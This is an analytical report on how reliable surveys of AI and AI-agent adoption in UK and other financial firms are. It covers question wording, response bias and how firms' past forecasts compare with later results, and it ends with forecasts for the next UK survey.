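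The Cloud Security Alliance reports that 62% of firms have deployed agents, which falls between the other two figures. It also reports that 93% of those firms grant agents autonomy, but this conflicts with the UK results less than it seems to, because the 93% includes firms whose staff actively oversee the agents.

Self-interest probably affects the choice of headline more than it affects the data. The Alliance's members include companies that sell security products. Cognetryx concludes that banks' controls lag behind their agents, which suits a company that sells to banks but may also be true. Regulators have the opposite interest, because their supervision looks adequate if firms control their agents tightly.

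Evident, a company that ranks large banks on their use of AI, relies on public disclosures instead of questionnaires. Anyone can check an announcement, but banks choose what to announce. They have good reason to publicise an assistant for 50,000 employees, and to keep quiet about exactly how their fraud models work or about a pilot that failed. Public disclosures therefore overrepresent new, visible, successful AI, and a bank with an active press office can look further ahead than it is. According to Burges Salmon, the Cambridge results agree with Evident's reports that mature AI use goes with heavy investment, but this is a very broad point of agreement.

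### How much the wording matters

The effect of survey design is easier to measure outside finance, because so many organisations survey AI adoption there. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) note in *Firm Data on AI* that recent estimates of adoption differ by more than a factor of ten.

The clearest evidence that wording affects firms' answers comes from the US Census Bureau, which surveys firms every two weeks. Until October 2025 it asked whether a firm had used AI "in producing goods or services". In November it began asking about use in "any of its business functions", and the measured adoption rate jumped from about 10% to 17%. Economists at the St. Louis Fed attribute the jump to the new question rather than a surge in AI use that month. A furniture maker that used AI only to write its adverts could have answered no in October and yes in November without changing how it used AI.

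That wording change multiplied the odds of a firm using AI by about 1.8. In the UK surveys, the same increase in odds would have raised the 2022 rate from 58% to 72%, most of the way to the 75% published for 2024, and the 2024 rate from 75% to 85%, almost exactly the 2026 rate. So a change of wording can raise a published rate by about as much as two years of real adoption.

The UK regulators changed their questions less than the US Census Bureau did. Their surveys already covered all parts of a firm, whereas the Census Bureau had been asking about a single purpose. But they replaced the term "machine learning" with "AI" in 2024, and in 2026 they named generative and agentic AI. Such wording can affect the answers. Based on the European pattern, the St. Louis Fed's economists expected 34% of US firms to report using AI for any purpose, twice what the new Census question found. One reason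 they give is that the European survey lists eight specific technologies, while the American one asks a single general question with a few examples. A manager is more likely to remember a transcription tool when speech recognition is on the list.

The Federal Reserve (2026) notes under its chart of the US series that the question changed, but the Bank of England did not include such a note in its 2024 report.

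The UK has an unusually good collection of general business surveys from about the same time. *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, 2026) describes the government's survey, which interviewed a representative sample by telephone. *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* (Ingham, 2026) gives the survey's headline result, a rise from 16% to 32% in a year. *Most UK firms now use AI as SMEs see roles unchanged* (IT Brief UK, 2026) reports a survey that the British Chambers of Commerce, a business association, worked on with the IT company Atos. Yotzov and colleagues questioned senior executives in four countries, and the ONS cites their UK figure.

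| UK survey | When | Who answered | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | January to April 2026 | 3,503 businesses, by telephone | 32% |
| ONS | June 2026 | Businesses with ten or more employees | 35% |
| Chambers of Commerce and Atos | Published March 2026 | Firms, 94% of them small or medium-sized | 54% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | November 2025 to January 2026 | Senior executives | 71% |
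| Bank of England and FCA | Closed 31 July 2026 | 196 financial firms | 86% |

The first four surveys cover the economy broadly, and their results range from 32% to 71% within about eight months. The range for US firms is wider. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that usage stayed between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026, while 78% of US firms in the executives' survey used at least one AI technology.

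The ONS points out that executives report more AI partly because they are asked about the whole firm. The St. Louis Fed's economists also attribute much of the difference to how the executive survey weights its answers. If a firm with 1,000 employees counts for 100 times as much as one with ten, the result moves towards the rate among large firms. Weighting can't be the whole explanation for the UK, because only 49% of the largest businesses in the ONS survey used AI, and no weighting by size would raise the ONS figure much above that, let alone to 71%. The rest must come from who replied and what they counted as use.

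In all of these surveys, a firm can count as using AI even if it uses very little. More than two thirds of the executives themselves used AI in a typical week, but for an average of only 1.5 hours. The ONS found that only 10% of businesses using AI used it extensively. The financial regulators also ask how many AI systems a firm has and which ones matter.

Small firms use AI less than large ones, so the Chambers of Commerce survey, which sampled almost entirely small and medium-sized firms, should have found a low rate of use. Instead, its figure was about 20 points higher than the government's. The most likely reason is that firms interested in AI were more willing to reply, which is also the main worry about the financial regulators' surveys.

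Yet the two surveys show adoption growing at a fairly similar pace. The Chambers of Commerce rate rose from 35% to 54% in about a year, multiplying the odds of adoption by 2.2, and the government's rose from 16% to 32%, multiplying them by 2.5. Each survey asked similar firms in a similar way both times, which cancelled out much of its bias. The financial regulators changed the question, the invitation or both in every round, and much less of the bias cancels out in their figures.

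The government's surveys also suggest that the gap between the regulators' figures and those for ordinary financial firms is narrowing. The UK government's plan for the sector put AI adoption at 21% for finance and real estate together in early 2025. Ingham reports 45% for real estate in 2026. If that still includes finance, smaller financial firms are catching up quickly, though the regulators' 86% is still nearly twice as high.

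### Which answers to trust most

An answer deserves more trust when the firm can look it up, when a supervisor could check it, and when the firm gains nothing from bending it. A bank's main cloud provider passes on every count, because the bank pays the bill. A rating of its own oversight fails on nearly all of them. The table runs from the most reliable answers to the least:

| Answer | Main source of error | Likely direction |
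|---|---|---|
| Whether a large bank or insurer uses AI at all | Broad definitions | Slightly high |
| Which outside companies supply its cloud and models | Suppliers hidden behind other suppliers | Concentration too low |
| Whether it has an AI policy | Policies that staff ignore | Accurate, but says little about practice |
| How many systems it has, and how many it bought | Incomplete lists | Too low, especially for bought systems |
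| The adoption rate for the whole sector | Voluntary replies | Too high |
| Whether it has deployed agents | Loose labels and partial replies | Too high |
| Which systems are highly material | Each firm's own yardstick | Not comparable between firms |
| Whether it understands and oversees its AI | Optimism and vague terms | Too high |

The finding that 2% of firms had broadly autonomous agents doesn't fit neatly into this order. It is quite good evidence that such agents were rare in mid-2026, because another survey, with no regulator involved, found almost the same. But the exact percentage is very unreliable, since one more firm ticking the box would have raised it by half.

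## How well have the surveys' own forecasts held up?

Supervisors also ask firms what they expect to do with AI over the next one to three years, and these forecasts can be checked against later editions of the same survey. UK firms have predicted fairly well how many of them would use AI, but they have mostly overestimated how many systems they would run.

### Whether firms would use AI at all

In 2022, 58% of UK respondents used machine learning and another 14% were on the way to using it, for a total of 72%. Two years later, 75% used AI and a further 10% planned to start within three years. That would bring the total to 85% by 2027, and the 2026 survey already found 86%.

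Both forecasts look accurate, and both came true early, but the 14% had no date attached. These were firms that the Bank of England had counted as developing machine learning, and a firm already building a model may have expected to launch it within months.

The dates don't line up either. Firms look three years ahead but the regulators now ask every two years, so the target date falls between editions. No UK survey covers 2025, and none is due in 2027. A fairer test is where firms should have been after two years. If two thirds of the planners had started by then, the rate would have been 67% in 2024 and 82% in 2026. The table compares those figures with two forecasts that ignore firms' plans:

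| Forecast | For 2024 | For 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No change since the last survey | 58% | 75% |
| Two thirds of the planners have started | 67% | 82% |
| Log-odds trend from the last two surveys | 52% | 87% |
| Published rate | 75% | 86% |

Both times, firms' plans were too low but more accurate than assuming no change. The trend line did better for 2026 but was badly wrong for 2024, because the odd fall between 2019 and 2022 made it slope downwards.

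These misses are within the usual margin of error, about eight points either way for the 118 firms in 2024 and five for the 196 in 2026. Very few firms also reported plans, about ten in 2022 and 12 in 2024.

A match in the total doesn't show that the firms with plans were the ones that adopted AI. Let $c$ be the share of planners who started by 2026 and $u$ the share of firms with no plans that started anyway. If the two samples had been identical, then

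$$75 + 10c + 15u = 86$$

If every firm that planned to adopt AI did so ($c = 1$), about 7% of the firms with no plans must have adopted it too. If only half of the planners did, that figure rises to 40%. Either firms carried out three-year plans in under two years, or many adopted AI without expecting to in 2024, or the 2026 survey attracted firms keener on AI. The last explanation doesn't require the firms to have forecast accurately, and it probably accounts for part of the match between forecast and outcome.

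### How many systems firms would run

Forecasts of how many systems each firm runs have a longer and worse record. In 2019, according to the Bank of England, the median bank had 5.5 live machine learning applications and expected 15.5 within three years, while the median insurer had 7.5 and expected 21.5.

The 2024 survey, two years after the forecast deadline, allows a rough check. It included 68 banks and 19 insurers. If the median number of use cases had reached the forecast 15.5 for banks and 21.5 for insurers, about 43 of these firms would have had more than 15. But only about 39 firms in the whole survey, of any type, had more than ten.

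The 2019 medians may have left out firms with no machine learning. In that case about 35 firms would be enough to meet the forecast, but only if nearly every firm with more than ten use cases were a bank or insurer with more than 15. So the forecast had probably still not been met in 2024, even though the regulators had widened the definition from machine learning to AI, which should have made it easier to meet.

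In 2022 respondents expected the median number of applications to grow 3.5-fold in three years, which at a steady pace means 2.3-fold in two. The median in 2024 was nine, so firms were on schedule only if the 2022 median was about four. That seems low, since most of the users in the sample were banks and insurers.

Most of the growth that firms expected would have had to come from projects they had not yet started. In 2019, firms had four applications in development for every six in use. If they had launched everything in development and retired nothing, the number in use would have risen by two thirds, but banks and insurers expected it almost to triple. The gap was wider in 2022, when only 10% of applications were not yet live.

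Firms also named old computer systems as their main obstacle in both years. A bank can buy a first AI system that hardly uses those older systems, but its twentieth may need data from a mortgage database built in the 1990s.

### Whether depth fell behind after 2024

In 2024, 56% of UK firms using AI had ten or fewer use cases, and respondents expected that share to fall to 31% in three years. They also expected the median number of use cases to rise from 9 to 21, and the share of firms with more than 50 to grow from 10% to nearly a quarter.

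If the share of firms with ten or fewer systems had fallen steadily from 56% to the planned 31%, it would have been about 39% in 2026. Wraight reports that it was almost half that year. If that means 48% of firms using AI, the share had fallen by about a third of the planned amount in two thirds of the time. The median firm would then have had just over ten systems, compared with about 16 on the planned path.

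However, the conclusion that firms fell behind depends on whether "almost half" includes firms with no AI. If it is a share of all 196 respondents, it covers about 94 firms, about 27 of which had no AI. That leaves 67 of the 169 firms using AI, or 40%, which is almost exactly on schedule. The 2024 figure covered only firms using AI, so the 2026 one probably does too, but that inference is weak evidence that firms fell behind.

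Because the respondents changed, the firms surveyed in 2024 could also have kept to their plans without the overall figures showing it. Suppose that the 88 or so AI users from 2024 all answered again, and that 39% of them now had ten or fewer systems, as expected. For the share among all users to reach 48%, 58% of the additional firms would need to have ten or fewer. That is close to the 56% found among all users in 2024, so the additional firms would only need to resemble typical users from two years earlier.

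The change of unit from use cases to systems adds doubt. Depth probably grew more slowly than firms expected, since it had done so before, but the 2026 figures alone are not enough to show it.

Executives across the economy also expect more from AI than they have seen so far. Yotzov and colleagues found that nine in ten reported no effect of AI on employment or productivity at their own firm over the previous three years. The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three. Employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5%. These forecasts can't be checked until about 2029, but a productivity forecast based on the executives' past experience would start well below 1.4%.

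### What firms expected of the risks

In 2022 respondents rated the risks of machine learning as low to medium, and expected them to stay there for three years. By mid-2026, according to DIGIT, 57% rated the risk of criminals or others exploiting AI-related cyber threats at scale as high or severe, and 80% expected it to be high or severe over the next one to three years.

The earlier question was mostly about a firm's own models, while the later one includes attacks from outside. This difference may explain the missed forecast, because firms know their own projects but had little reason in October 2022 to foresee what attackers would do with language models.

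Firms were better at predicting which risks would matter. In 2024 they ranked cyber security as the biggest risk to the financial system, both then and in three years' time, and it was still the biggest in 2026. They expected the risk from dependence on critical suppliers to increase most. The Bank of England predicted more reliance on third parties, whose share of UK systems then rose from 33% to 39%.

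### Projects in development elsewhere

Luxembourg provides the best test of whether projects in development turn into live systems. Its banks and its payment and e-money institutions reported 158 use cases in 2021–22. If 59% were in production, the same share as in the whole sample that year, about 93 were live and 65 were in development. If all 65 had launched and none had been retired, these firms would have had about 158 live use cases by 2024.

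In 2024 the same types of firm reported 178 use cases across all stages. Among all respondents that year, 54% of use cases were in production, a share that would give about 96 live use cases at these firms. The true number may be somewhat higher, because banks have more machine learning than fund managers and machine learning is more often in production, but even a 65% share would give only 116. Many of the 65 projects must have failed, replaced older systems, or been dropped in favour of generative tools that did not exist when firms filled in the first questionnaire.

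Switzerland's supervisor found nine applications in development for every five in use. If all of them went live, the number in use would grow by 180%, but growth will be far lower if Swiss projects fare like Luxembourg's. The supervisor has not yet published a second count.

The EU's insurance authority asked about all AI in its first survey and only generative AI in its second, so the later figure can't show whether insurers' expectations for AI in general were right. Canada has a later figure, but from a different group of firms. Extending the Canadian supervisors' trend from 50% in 2023 gives about 62% in early 2026, when nearly all of the central bank's 54 respondents said they used AI. A trend line can at best predict the next result of the same survey, and is little help in predicting the result of a survey with other respondents.

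### How old the figures are when they appear

All of these figures describe the past, some of them the fairly distant past:

| Survey | Fieldwork ended | Published | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, 2019 | By June 2019 | October 2019 | About 4 months |
| Luxembourg, first review | January 2022 | May 2023 | 16 months |
| Luxembourg, second review | August 2024 | May 2025 | 9 months |
| UK, 2026 | 31 July 2026 | 26 October 2026 | 3 months |

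Survey results can be a year or two out of date by the time they are published. Luxembourg's first review found that 30% of firms used AI. The odds of a firm there using AI grew by about 23% a year, so the share was probably about 37% when the review was published.

People keep quoting a survey figure until a new one replaces it. The UK government's AI plan for financial services, published on 14 July 2026, used the regulators' figure of 75%, which was nearly 20 months old. The plan noted that a new survey was under way. Firms were filling it in that month, and the new figure was 86%.

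The next UK edition should appear in 2028. If it keeps to the same calendar, the 86% adoption rate will be about 27 months old when it is replaced. This is a small problem for the adoption rate, which can't rise much further, but figures on agents will go out of date much faster.

### Adoption beside AI capability

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, published in November 2026 by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, estimates that the length of task a model can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. METR measures length by the time a skilled person would need, and counts a task as one a model can complete if it succeeds half the time. That length was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

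If that pace held, the length would grow by the following factor over $m$ months:

$$2^{m/3.6}$$

The factor is about 1.8 over the three months between the close of the 2026 UK survey and its publication. It would be about 22 over the 16 months that Luxembourg's first review took to appear, and about 100 over the two years between UK surveys. In the two years to 2026, the odds that a UK respondent used AI roughly doubled, and the total number of systems reported grew at least 2.3-fold.

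These quantities have different units, so the gap doesn't mean banks are 50 times too slow. METR tests mostly software tasks, and a success rate of one in two is far too low for sending payments. Its figure also describes the best models at release, while a bank may need months to approve a system and years to connect it to its other systems.

The comparison does show how little a count of systems can capture. Suppose a bank listed one coding assistant in both 2024 and 2026. In 2024 it suggested the next few lines of a program, and by 2026, after upgrades by its supplier, it could work through a whole day's programming task. The bank's total and adoption rate would be unchanged. Only the questions on autonomy could show the difference, and the UK regulators did not ask about agents by level of autonomy until 2026.

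This probably explains the largest gap in the firms' own forecasts. The expectations that the UK regulators highlighted in 2024 covered tasks such as customer support and the number of use cases, but not agents. Two years later, 80% of the firms that completed the full survey had agents.

The autonomy figures may already be out of date. On 26 November the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) said that frontier AI capabilities had kept growing since July, notably in the sophistication of agents and in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It also pointed to recent incidents that showed how hard agents are to control. Better agents make it easier for firms to drop human approval, but the incidents give risk managers a reason to keep it.

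### A forecast for 2028

For the adoption rate, the simplest method is to extend the log-odds trend. The result depends on which part of the record the forecaster trusts:

| Assumption | UK rate in 2028 |
|---|---|
| The pace of 2022 to 2026 continues | 93% |
| That pace continues, but 5% of firms never adopt AI | 91% |
| That pace halves | 90% |
| The slower pace of 2019 to 2026 continues | 89% |

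The trend line has forecast well once and badly once, and a change in wording and respondents contributed to the good result. A central forecast of about 91% seems sensible, with an 80% chance that the published rate falls between 86% and 95%.

That range assumes another voluntary survey. If the regulators made the questionnaire compulsory, as Luxembourg did, the reported adoption rate could fall by 20 points without any firm giving up AI. A forecaster should give that possibility its own probability, because a range wide enough to include it would be useless.

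For agents there is no trend to extend, since the UK survey has measured them only once. The plans that firms reported for the next 12 months are the main evidence. They need a discount, because Luxembourg's experience suggests that many projects never launch, and an addition, because some firms without plans will start anyway. The formula is the one that applied to adoption:

$$\text{future share} = \text{current share} + c \times \text{planned} + u \times \text{no plans}$$

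In 2026, 16% of firms had agents that communicate with customers automatically, another 18% planned to adopt them, and 66% had no plans. If 30% of the planners and 2% of the others adopt them, the share in 2028 will be about 23%. If 80% and 10% do, it will be about 37%. Both pairs of rates are guesses, because no survey has published the share of planners who go ahead ($c$) or the share of other firms who adopt anyway ($u$) for agents, and the next survey will come a full year after the 12 months covered by the firms' plans. About 30% is a reasonable central forecast, slightly below the 34% that the plans imply.

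Firms' plans to adopt AI agents of any kind are of little use for forecasting because 80% of firms already had an agent. It would be more useful to forecast the share of firms with agents that can act, but the published plans don't cover it.

### Questions that the next edition can settle

A forecasting question about these surveys should specify which publication will settle it, what the percentage is a share of, and how it will be settled if the regulators change their wording. "Will most UK banks use autonomous AI by 2027?" does none of this. There will be no survey that year, "banks" leaves out more than half of the firms the regulators cover, and "autonomous" could mean any of three levels of autonomy.

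The questions below would work for the next Bank of England and FCA survey, if it comes out by the end of 2028. The probabilities are rough starting points:

| Question | Figure in 2026 | Chance of yes |
|---|---|---|
| Will at least 90% of responding firms use AI? | 86% | 65% |
| Will fewer than 40% of firms using AI have ten or fewer systems? | Almost half | 55% |
| Will third-party implementations be at least 45% of all systems? | 39% | 45% |
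| Will at least 34% of full-survey firms have agents that handle customer communications? | 16% | 40% |
| Will at least 5% of full-survey firms have broadly autonomous agents? | 2% | 60% |

The last probability reflects how few firms would need to change for the answer to be yes. Only two firms reported this in 2026, but with 105 full responses, five would round to 5%. That would happen if three of the 23 firms whose agents needed approval for certain actions dropped that requirement. Agents will also have had two more years to improve by then. The main argument for no is that firms may keep requiring approval indefinitely, as their cautious plans for payments and trades suggest.

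A single firm could decide whether a 3% threshold is met, while reaching 10% would take about nine more firms. Even with a 5% threshold, a surprising result in either direction should change a forecaster's mind only a little.

The question about ten or fewer systems needs the most careful wording. It has to specify firms that use AI, because including firms with no systems could move the figure by eight points or more. If the next edition gives the figure only as a share of all respondents, the forecaster can subtract the non-users, as long as the question allows for that in advance.

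Forecasting questions about these surveys need wording that allows for changes in the survey, more than most forecasting questions do. The UK regulators have changed the definition of AI, the unit they count or the way they invite firms in every edition so far. A good question therefore names a fallback, such as the nearest equivalent category in the published report, and is void if no equivalent exists. Without that rule, forecasters may end up predicting how the regulators will phrase the questionnaire.
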